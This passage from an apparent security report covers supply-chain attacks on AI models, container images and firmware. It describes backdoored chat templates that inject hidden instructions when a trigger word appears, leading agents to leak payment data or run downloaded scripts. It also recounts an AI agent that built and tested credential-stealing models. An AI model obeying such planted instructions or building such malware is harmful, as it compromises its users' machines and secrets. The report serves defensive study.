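In another experiment, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included it in 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger.

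Most of these tests used one inference engine, llama.cpp. The researchers repeated them with three of the models on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. The similarity makes sense because all four engines run the template before passing any input to the model.

Altered templates also worked on AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. A shopping agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with one model, 69% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most cases where the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, rather than recognising the attack.

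Defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions in web pages or emails) did little, because they filter material that arrives after the template has taken effect. One defence cut the attack's success rate on another benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks.

### Checking templates

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag them. These scanners look for malware, unsafe loading and known types of malicious file, and the chat template contained only ordinary text and conditions. Hugging Face told the researchers in June 2025 that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

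Templates are much easier to check than weights because people can read them. A user can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Even Syft's hash of GGUF header data should change if someone edits the template. For safetensors models, the template is usually in a small text file beside the weights, so a hash of the weights alone would not cover it.

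The main difficulty is that many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, and a comparison flags those changes as well. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching instead for templates that check the user's message for specific words and then add an instruction. This search would have caught the altered models they examined, but an attacker could disguise the pattern.

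An allowlist may be more practical for a model hub. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A small team could read every one, record the hashes of those it approved, and review new templates as they appeared.

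## Counts across Docker Hub and Hugging Face

Researchers scan public registries in bulk to find out how often attackers use these methods outside the laboratory. On Docker Hub, nearly every popular image contains a known vulnerability. Malicious files are much rarer. Counts on Hugging Face range from one malicious model in 900 to one in 650,000, depending on which models the researchers scanned and what they looked for.

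### ChimangoScan

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) ran six open-source scanners on 52,895 images for *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*. Earlier studies that compared several scanners covered a few hundred images at most.

The researchers first had to list the repositories on Docker Hub, whose search returns at most 10,000 results. Their system, ChimangoScan, searched for names by their first character and added another character whenever a search hit the limit (`py`, then `pya`, `pyb` and so on). After about two million searches over several months, it had found 12.7 million public repositories, probably nearly all of them.

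Of these repositories, 113 account for 60.6% of the 663.8 billion recorded downloads, while the median repository has 62. The researchers therefore ranked images by "exposure", which is an image's own downloads plus the downloads of images built on top of it. If an image is built on several others, only the most downloaded of those is credited with its downloads, so no download counts twice. Alpine Linux ranked first with about 83 billion, of which roughly 71 billion were downloads of images built on it.

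The researchers scanned the `latest` version of each of the 52,895 top-ranked images, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. They used Trivy, Grype and Google's OSV-Scanner to look for known vulnerabilities, Syft to list components, Dockle to check for insecure settings, and TruffleHog to search for passwords and other secrets.

Kapelinski and colleagues found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images and at least one rated critical in 93.4%. Earlier studies reported similar figures, including 98.4% of 380 images in 2023. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

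Popular images were no safer than others, with a correlation of −0.01 between an image's downloads and its number of vulnerabilities. Age made more difference. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Flaws in base images also spread widely. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, directly affected 23,013 of the scanned images and at least 1.1 million more that were built on them.

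None of the six tools checks for tampering, so these results can't show how common it is.

### How far the scanners agreed

Kapelinski and colleagues counted each pairing of a vulnerability and a package once per image, which gave 80.7 million distinct findings. Only 2.7% of these appeared in the results of all three vulnerability scanners, while 66.8% came from just one scanner. The best scanner found only two-thirds of the total.

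Most of the disagreement involved OSV-Scanner. Trivy and Grype shared 22.2 million findings, but OSV-Scanner reported only about a tenth of those. Some of this gap may come from the mismatched names and identifiers that controlled tests had already found.

Trivy also failed to finish scanning about a fifth of the images, while the other five tools each finished 94.6% to 98.8% of them. The researchers ran copies of Trivy in parallel, and the copies had to take turns using a cache on the disk. Four in five of Trivy's errors were timeouts while waiting for the cache, so giving each copy its own cache would probably have prevented most of the failures.

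The failed scans explain little of the disagreement. If findings were spread evenly across images, excluding those scans would raise the three-way agreement from 2.7% to only about 3.4%. The failures matter more to an organisation that runs Trivy in parallel, because it could leave a fifth of its images unscanned without noticing if its report shows only findings.

TruffleHog flagged 76.9% of the images as containing secrets, but many of its detections were false alarms. The researchers checked a random sample of 1,100 detections by hand, and only three looked like working credentials. Most of the others were package checksums and operating-system data. Blocking every flagged image would stop most of Docker Hub's popular images and catch very few leaked credentials.

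### Images built for machine learning

The main count of machine-learning images is much smaller and older. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined 15 containers that trained, fine-tuned or served models with TensorFlow or PyTorch. Grype found between 390 and 2,641 CVEs in each container, but the 15 containers used only eight different images.

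The researchers ran each container's task, recorded which files it opened, and deleted the rest. This removed between 66% and 99% of the CVEs, and the containers still worked. Most CVEs were in general-purpose packages. In one image for serving TensorFlow models, 462 of the 887 CVEs were in a package of Linux kernel header files. Those CVEs are a low priority in a container because it uses the host's kernel.

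Machine-learning packages took up 53% to 97% of the space in these containers but accounted for few of the CVEs. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this code was more secure or fewer people had looked for flaws in it. The counts also varied by framework. TensorFlow 2.6.0 had 218 CVEs, while PyTorch 1.12.1 had one. A long vulnerability report for an AI image may therefore mostly concern software the model never uses.

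Nobody appears to have published a newer count of this kind. The 2022 study predates vLLM, so the number of known flaws in a typical language-model server today is an open question.

### Malicious images and models

In 2020, Peiyu Liu and colleagues found 42 malicious images among 2,227,244 on Docker Hub, according to Kapelinski and colleagues. That is about one in 53,000. A 2025 study, Dr. Docker, also looked for malware but used a corporate antivirus product, which makes its verdicts hard for other researchers to reproduce.

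Hugging Face has been the subject of more counts than Docker Hub. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) ran a scanner called MalHug on a copy of the site kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They listed 760,999 models and analysed the 705,991 they could access, although 133,058 of those repositories were empty. MalHug flagged 91 models as malicious. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer or stole information, and others were harmless demonstrations by researchers.

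Later projects ran the models and watched what they did. MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files, and Digregorio and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Pradhan and colleagues note that ModelTracer had earlier found 14 malicious models among 12,793.

The newest of these tools, ModelShield, records a model's requests to the operating system and traces each one to the step of loading or running the model that caused it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, but the researchers classed only two as real-world malware. It found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. In a longer run on Hugging Face, up to 19 August, it scanned 224,164 models and found another 105, and the researchers again classed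 only two as real-world malware.

The figure of two is the better guide to how often users meet a real attack, while 41 is more useful for judging Hugging Face's defences. If a harmless demonstration stays on the site, a harmful file could too.

The count also depends on the scanner. Of the four static scanners, ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 models, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. ModelShield misses some malicious models too. Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 of the models, checked every alarm by hand and confirmed eight models as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight.

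### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious models are this rare, even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models among Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public repositories. At that rate, a scanner that catches 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would catch about five malicious models and raise about 3,273 false alarms.

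- True alarms: 5 × 0.99, or about 5
- False alarms: 3,273,384 × 0.001, or about 3,273

Only about one alarm in 660 is real, although the scanner is right about 99.9% of the clean models.

The chance that an alarm is real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that are malicious, d is the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The table applies the same imaginary scanner to the other counts.

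| Count | Malicious | Scanned | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | 5 | 3,273,389 | 0.15% |
| ModelShield, real-world malware only | 2 | 105,000 | 1.9% |
| Düzgün, repositories with GGUF files | 5 | 226,310 | 2.1% |
| MalHug | 91 | 705,991 | 11% |
| MOAT | 23 | 77,974 | 23% |
| ModelShield, all malicious models | 41 | 105,000 | 28% |
| ModelTracer | 14 | 12,793 | 52% |

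If about one model in 1,000 were malicious, half the alarms would be real. The number of GGUF repositories comes from *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). All five models in Düzgün's count were GGUF models, so the smaller total gives a better estimate for someone choosing a GGUF model.

Real scanners can do much worse than the hypothetical one. In the test on 10,000 models, at least one of the four static scanners flagged 565 models, and only about one in 70 of those was malicious. The share was this low even though malicious models were far more common in the test than in Düzgün's count, because the scanners together wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean models.

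Published alarm totals therefore need careful reading. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million Hugging Face models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" across 51,700 of them. If all 51,700 were malicious, the rate would be about one in 77, more than ten times the highest rate in the table.

False alarms are easier to handle when many have the same cause. MalHug's first filter flagged 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a common Python function, in model files. Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use among them, so one better rule could remove thousands of alarms.

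A hub could also run a slower test on only the models that a fast scanner flags. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day. At that speed it could check all 3,278 alarms in the example within a day, whereas checking every repository would take almost two years. But a malicious model would go undetected if either scanner missed it.

### What the counts miss

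The five malicious models Düzgün found are unlikely to be the only ones on Hugging Face. Ali and Case found 146 earlier the same year, while scanning far fewer models. Hugging Face may have removed some of those before Düzgün's scan in November, and the two projects looked for different things. None of these counts includes backdoors in weights, because no scanner can yet search for them across millions of models.

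Some malicious pages contain no harmful model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that steer visitors towards information-stealing malware. A scanner that examines only model files would not flag a page that merely links to malware.

Download figures are a poor guide to the number of victims. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model passed 200,000 downloads in a day, but HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls that figure "likely artificially inflated". The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and said the attackers were suspected of inflating the number to make the model look trustworthy. Even a real download could infect only a Windows computer, and only if someone ran the included script. Security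 researchers also download models in bulk. The MalHug project alone analysed 179.4 terabytes of models and datasets.

These counts cover only public repositories. Many organisations keep images and models in private registries, where an attacker could replace a file without affecting any public count. MalHug also excluded about 55,000 Hugging Face models because access to them was restricted. Even a complete census of Docker Hub would miss important public images for AI servers, because NVIDIA distributes many through its own registry. Four of the eight images in the 2022 machine-learning study came from that registry.

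## Case reports of tampered models and container images

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a researcher with the security project Malspark, checked every public model repository on Hugging Face without running any files. The scan read 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün counted five malicious models. They came from two accounts, and none relied on pickle.

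| Account | Model | Downloads by 27 November | Where the attack was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | After the weights, and in the chat template |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | After the weights (compressed), and in the chat template |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model | 482 in total | In the chat template only |

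All five pages advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Such versions rarely come from the original developer (KIberblick, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026), so users also have to trust whoever made the change.

### Mir2k and timdedid

A GGUF file's header gives the position of each tensor, or block of weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read the tensors at those positions and ignore anything after the last one. Mir2k put a Windows trojan in that space. The model worked normally, and loading it did not start the trojan.

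Malware hidden in a model file needs something else to extract it. This was also the main limitation of *EvilModel*. Mir2k used the chat template, which added an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a particular command. A Windows user who ran that command would unpack and start the trojan. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

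Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected to appear soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k uploaded the two real models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November, adding the instruction that triggers the trojan. A team that reviewed the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the files before the change still have the trojan, but not the instruction.

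The timdedid models carried the attack in their template, not in a hidden program. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling AI agents that can run commands to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work without any action by the user, but only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

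Fogel and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of template attack in the laboratory. Düzgün found no earlier public report of Mir2k's combination of a trojan placed after the weights and a template changed days later.

### What the scanners missed and what stayed online

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. A GGUF file contains no pickle data for a pickle scanner to examine. In one model, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus engines look for. In the other, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it.

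File size may also have mattered. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 gigabytes for malware, and a model with nine billion parameters is normally larger than that. But a July 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company scans every file at each update and mentions no size limit. The documentation may have changed, or the limit may appear on another page.

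A much simpler check would have found the trojan. A scanner can use the header to find where the last tensor ends and compare that position with the file size. For the uncompressed version, the difference would have been about 12 megabytes. The check doesn't require prior knowledge of the malware, and it would have worked before Mir2k changed the templates. Safetensors files don't have this problem because their loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

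The templates needed a separate check. Fogel and colleagues suggest an allowlist of approved templates, which would have held back all five models for review if Hugging Face had repeated the check after each update.

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Faisal reports that Hugging Face then disabled them for breaching its content policy, and that downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November.

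Disabling the repositories did not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models in Ollama's public model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the match without downloading the model, by comparing the hash in Ollama's listing with the one in Düzgün's report. Ollama could have automated this comparison once the hash was public, although it would catch only exact copies.

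The "2400+ victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is a count of downloads, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. For the Mir2k models, the number of infections depends on how many people ran a strange command at the top of a chatbot's reply, which could be very few. Most other coverage repeats Düzgün's analysis, so it adds little independent evidence, though KIberblick's hash comparison is an exception.

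### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November, three days before Düzgün's report, JFrog described malicious models that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's research, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*.

A new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, apparently a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The files held code for stealing passwords and access keys instead of weights. There were three ways for the code to run:

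- **Python files:** The model's configuration pointed to the attacker's own code, which would run if the user had allowed custom code from the repository.
- **Pickle files:** Two files contained the same malicious code, but PyTorch's weights-only mode would block them.
- **Chat template:** The template tried to break out of the restricted environment in which it runs. Hugging Face's transformers library prevents this, but some inference servers run templates without that protection.

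Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the computer that had created it. It collected that computer's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. The secrets included an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. They showed that the attacker was using ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built and tested the models, but has not identified the person directing it.

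The account then uploaded nine deliberately malformed repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer. About five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The malicious code was in the Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. An inventory tool that looks for weight files would probably not have listed a model either.

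To detect the theft, a scanner would have had to inspect the Python code or load the model in an isolated environment with custom code enabled. Loading the model might have worked because the code had to contact Hugging Face to send out the stolen data. On an ordinary server, that traffic could easily look normal. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

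Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim. The campaign appears to have failed, but it shows how easily an attacker can test variations on a live hub. The second model checked for settings used by a particular kind of model-serving system, so the attacker may have been preparing for a specific target.

### Two impostors from earlier in 2026

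*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March attack that used a supposed Qwen2 language model with no real weights. The model consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that, when loaded, would give the attacker remote command-line control of the computer. The repository had 108 downloads in the three days before its removal.

Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported "No issue" or not finished. Hugging Face explains that a file without a result may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning doesn't mean the file passed. Checking the file size would have been enough to raise suspicion, since even the smallest Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes. The security company ReversingLabs had earlier found other models that opened this kind of remote connection, which it named "nullifAI", according to heise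 online's *Hugging Face*.

The fake Privacy Filter model in May relied more on impersonation. HiddenLayer found that the attackers had copied the description of OpenAI's real model almost word for word and used a similar name. The page became one of the most popular on Hugging Face, and a script included with the model installed password-stealing malware. Users could have identified the fake without analyzing the code by checking whether OpenAI owned the account.

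In all these cases the attackers published under accounts they controlled. The files were exactly what those accounts had released, so a valid signature or matching hash would have protected users only if they also knew which publisher to trust. In the main container cases of 2026, the attackers instead used the accounts of genuine publishers.

### How attackers took over Trivy

In March 2026, attackers put malware into Trivy, the scanner that appears in most of the controlled tests of container images. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The attackers changed the program, its images on Docker Hub, and its GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps that other projects add to their automated builds.

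| Time in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole an access token |
| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the breach and replaced credentials, but missed some |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attackers began redirecting the Actions' version tags to malicious code; they also published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 |
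| 19 March, 20:38 | The Trivy team identified the attack and began removing the malicious files |
| 20 March, 05:40 | The exposure period for the main Action ended |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | The attackers, who had regained access, published two more malicious images on Docker Hub |
| 23 March, about 08:00 | Docker and Aqua removed the malicious images |

The malware searched for cloud passwords, SSH keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address resembling Aqua's. A scanner is a useful place for such code because organisations often run it on build servers that hold these secrets. In the altered Action, about half of the 204-line script stole data. The rest was the original scanning code, so the scan still ran and printed its usual results, giving users no reason to suspect the scanner.

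The attackers moved 75 or 76 of the main Action's 77 version tags to forged versions (Aqua gives both figures). Many projects request an Action by its tag, so their next build ran the new code without any change to the project. The attackers copied the original authors, dates and descriptions to make the forgeries convincing. But the forged versions lacked the originals' signatures, and some carried dates from 2021 even though they built on code from March 2026. An automated check could have caught either discrepancy.

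GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked the tags after changing them, in which case the badge would have been accurate but misleading. The redirected tags did not affect projects that requested the Action by the full hash of a clean version.

That precaution would not have helped someone who updated to the malicious 0.69.4 program, since it was a new release with a new hash. The attackers published it through Trivy's own release automation, so a provenance record might have correctly named Aqua's build system as the source.

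The later Docker images were easier to recognise as fakes. Researchers at the security company Socket found that versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had no matching releases on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026). Comparing the image registry with the project's GitHub releases would have revealed the mismatch. Users who pulled the `latest` tag could also receive a malicious image, as Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists it among the affected tags.

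Aqua's account is useful evidence about the entry point because the company admits it failed to replace every stolen credential. An early outside analysis, BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026), had reached a similar conclusion, though its researchers had not checked every detail. Aqua has more reason to play down the effect on its paid products. It found no sign that the attack had reached them, and explains that they use a separate build system and adopt changes from the open-source version only after a delay.

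The total harm is uncertain. Aqua told users to replace every secret that an affected build could have reached, and warned that attackers were using stolen credentials to spread malware through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of the foundation's projects used the Action, which measures exposure but doesn't show whether anything was stolen.

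The security company Mandiant gave the largest estimate, that the attack could eventually affect 10,000 victims. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news summary, cites a CyberScoop article for this estimate and reports that the attack had already reached more than 1,000 online business services. Neither number is a firm count, because this is a third-hand account of a forecast.

An attack like this could reach the example chat assistant even if its vLLM image and model were clean. If the security team ran the altered scanner on its build server, the attackers could steal the password for the image registry and later replace the scanned image. None of the accounts describes this happening to an AI system, but the malware searched for container-registry credentials.

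### A second scanner on Docker Hub

On 22 April, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious images of KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in infrastructure configuration files. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) stresses that in both the KICS and Trivy attacks, the attackers used the publisher's normal release process and did not break into Docker's systems. A check of who uploaded the images would therefore have shown the publisher's real account.

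The KICS malware collected the results of users' scans, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers, according to WeAreDevelopers' description of the conference talk *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*. Those results can list an organisation's weak points, so even an accurate scan could help the attackers. Docker's discovery after 83 minutes limited the exposure, but anyone whose automated build fetched the image during that time could still have lost data. Users who requested a known clean image by its digest would not have received the malicious replacement.

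### Attacks that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often attackers tamper with models or images. JFrog and Düzgün published their findings within four days of each other, which may have been because attacks had become more common, because more researchers were looking, or by coincidence. Even the complete Malspark scan covered only one day, and if Düzgün had run it on 25 November, Mir2k's templates would still have been clean.

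The reports are also biased toward attacks that are easy to notice. Mir2k's models printed a suspicious command at the top of every reply, the ARTEX agent published its own passwords, and Trivy's attackers changed dozens of tags at once. A single altered image in a private registry would be much harder to notice.

None of the model cases involved a backdoor in the weights. Attackers may not need one when they can upload a malicious script or edit a template in a few minutes. But researchers have much better tools for finding malicious scripts and edited templates than backdoors, so backdoored models could already be in use without appearing in these reports.

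A flaw on Docker Hub shows how long an opportunity for tampering can go unnoticed. In October 2026, Docker fixed the critical flaw, which was in how the site converted accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw* (2026). It had existed for two years and could let one user publish images as another. Docker found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but an image published this way would have appeared under the real publisher's name, and investigators would have had to distinguish it from two years of ordinary updates.

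## Firmware: field surveys, disclosed flaws and attacks

The attacks on models and images put malicious code in files on a disk, where a scanner might find it. Attackers can also hide code in firmware, which is stored in flash chips on the circuit boards. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk but not these chips, so the malicious code is still there when the new system starts.

### What firmware can reach on an AI server

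UEFI loads the operating system into memory, so altered boot firmware can change the kernel before it runs. The kernel controls every program that runs on it, including vLLM and any scanner on the host. In principle, an altered kernel could give a hashing program the original weight file and give vLLM a different one.

An attacker who controlled the BMC could use a cruder method, restarting the server from a disk image on another computer and then editing the weights or the chat template on the server's disk. Disk encryption would make this harder, and a later hash check would expose the edit because it changes an ordinary file.

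Altered firmware on the GPU, or on a network card with access to memory, might modify the weights while the model runs, without changing the file on disk.

### A firmware scan, step by step

Suppose the team behind the chat assistant wants to scan its server's BMC and UEFI firmware.

1. **Obtain the image.** The team usually downloads the manufacturer's update file. It can also read the flash chip, either through the running system or with a hardware reader attached to the chip.
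2. **Unpack it.** BMC firmware usually contains a small Linux system in a compressed file system. A UEFI image contains many separate modules.
3. **Identify the programs.** The scanner often has no package records to read. It searches for text such as a library's name and version, or compares the code with fingerprints of known libraries.
4. **Match versions.** It looks up the programs it has identified in a vulnerability database.
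5. **Search for known bad content.** This includes byte patterns from earlier malware, default passwords and leaked cryptographic keys.

If a manufacturer encrypts its firmware updates and keeps the key inside the device, a scanner cannot unpack them. The scan report may then list a single file with no vulnerabilities, much like the empty SBOMs that some generators produced when they found no lock file.

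Even when a firmware image is readable, the version of its code is hard to determine. A UEFI module normally carries an identifier that stays the same between releases, so it shows which module is present but not how old the code is. Server manufacturers also number their firmware in their own ways, so a scanner needs information from the manufacturer to determine whether a release contains a particular fix.

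Manufacturers can also copy a fix into old code without changing its version text, as Red Hat did with the requests library. A scanner that relies on that text then raises a false alarm. A scanner can also miss a flaw if a later update removes the fix. In November 2025, Ubuntu's *edk2 regression* (2025) announced that an update to the UEFI firmware for virtual machines removed two recent security fixes because they had broken network boot. A scanner that treated every release after the first fixed one as safe would have missed both flaws.

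Testing the firmware's behaviour avoids the version problem. *PixieFail*, by the French security company Quarkslab, describes nine flaws in the network-boot code of EDK II, the open-source project behind most UEFI firmware. It includes scripts that detect seven of them this way. But someone has to write a test for each flaw, and network-boot code runs only while a machine is booting from the network.

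A clean scan of the manufacturer's firmware file doesn't rule out problems on the server, because the chip's contents may differ from the download. To check the server, the team has to read the chip, which also holds settings, serial numbers and logs. A hash of the whole chip will therefore rarely match a hash of the download, so the scanner has to compare the code regions separately.

Reading the chip through the running system has another weakness, because altered firmware may control what is returned. The malware iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021, infected the BMCs of HPE servers. It blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed, and displayed the new version number. An inventory tool that read the version from the BMC would have recorded the server as up to date. A hardware reader avoids this problem, but it requires a technician, an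 open server and some downtime, which is hard to arrange for thousands of machines.

### BMCs within an attacker's reach

runZero, a company that sells tools for finding devices on networks, looked for BMCs from the outside. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, it disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and other makers. Its scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

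An exposed BMC is one that strangers can reach over the internet, which is a bad idea because so few people need access to it. An exposed BMC may not have any of the new flaws, and the totals don't show how many of the servers run AI models. BMCs on internal networks matter too, because an attacker who has broken into one office computer may be able to reach them.

In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced that runZero had also found critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source project on which several manufacturers base their BMC firmware. The flaws were in code for IPMI, a long-standing protocol for managing servers remotely. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain more rights than the administrator had granted.

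If a server maker's SBOM listed OpenBMC, customers could check for such flaws without waiting for the maker's advisory. NVIDIA and other companies base server firmware on OpenBMC, so some GPU servers may need this check too.

runZero's network survey and a firmware scan answer different questions. The survey finds BMCs that an organisation may have forgotten, but a reply over the network reveals little about the code inside. A scan of the firmware can reveal more about the code but needs someone to know that the device exists.

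### An 18-year-old flaw in boot firmware

On 22 October 2026, TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, published an advisory for CVE-2026-97631 and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), the flaw affected most of the world's server vendors because AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which supply UEFI firmware to hardware makers, build on EDK II, as does Microsoft's Project Mu.

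The flaw is in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over the network. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, explains that this code copies incoming network error messages into a 504-byte space in memory without properly checking their length. A longer message overwrites the memory after that space. The boot environment lacks the defences that make such mistakes harder to exploit in an operating system.

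An attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the short time it is booting from the network. Crashing it is then straightforward. Running code also requires knowing the exact firmware build, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May using its Gemini models. Its engineers then built a working attack in the laboratory. Their code repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash and disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, the UEFI feature meant to block unsigned software, was still enabled. A tool that only checked whether Secure Boot was enabled would have reported nothing wrong.

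An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September by reading the source code, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers. Google and Anthropic traced the faulty length calculation to April 2008. Early coverage gave the flaw's age as 16 years, counting from November 2010, when a change brought it into the code for IPv6, the newer internet protocol.

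Quarkslab's nine flaws, made public in January 2024, were in the same package. Researchers then ran more automated tests on the code, but Kershaw notes that those tests missed this flaw. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

#### Who was exposed

Red Hat says machines that boot from a local disk or are already running are not exposed through this route. The server in the example deployment would probably be safe if it starts from its own disk. A company that network-boots hundreds of GPU servers to install them would be exposed during installation. Machines in some computing clusters boot from the network every time they start, which gives an attacker many more chances.

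Malicious code delivered through the flaw runs once and does not survive a restart by itself, but it runs early enough to install malware that does. HD Moore, runZero's founder, told Ars Technica that an attacker with brief network access could also use the flaw to break disk encryption, which would remove one of the obstacles to editing a model through the BMC.

ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks exploiting the bug by 2 December. CISA had not added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Three GitHub repositories reportedly held exploit code, though ThreatRoundup warns that fake exploits are common.

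#### Where the fixes stood

Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 to give manufacturers time to prepare. But in September, when most manufacturers had no update ready, AMI posted the fix publicly on GitHub with details of the flaw. Anyone could then compare the old and new code to learn how to trigger the flaw.

ThreatRoundup, drawing on The Hacker News, listed the state of the fixes in early December:

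| Supplier | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| EDK II | Merged on 15 October; included in the November stable release |
| Microsoft's Project Mu | Fixed in release branches on 26 October |
| HPE | Fixed firmware for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra, with builds dated 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Fixed firmware model by model; many older boards only "by request" |
| AMD | Refers customers to their hardware maker |
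| Debian | Stable releases still unfixed |
| Ubuntu | Marked "needs evaluation" |
| Amazon Linux | Version 2 fixed on 30 October; version 2023 not affected |

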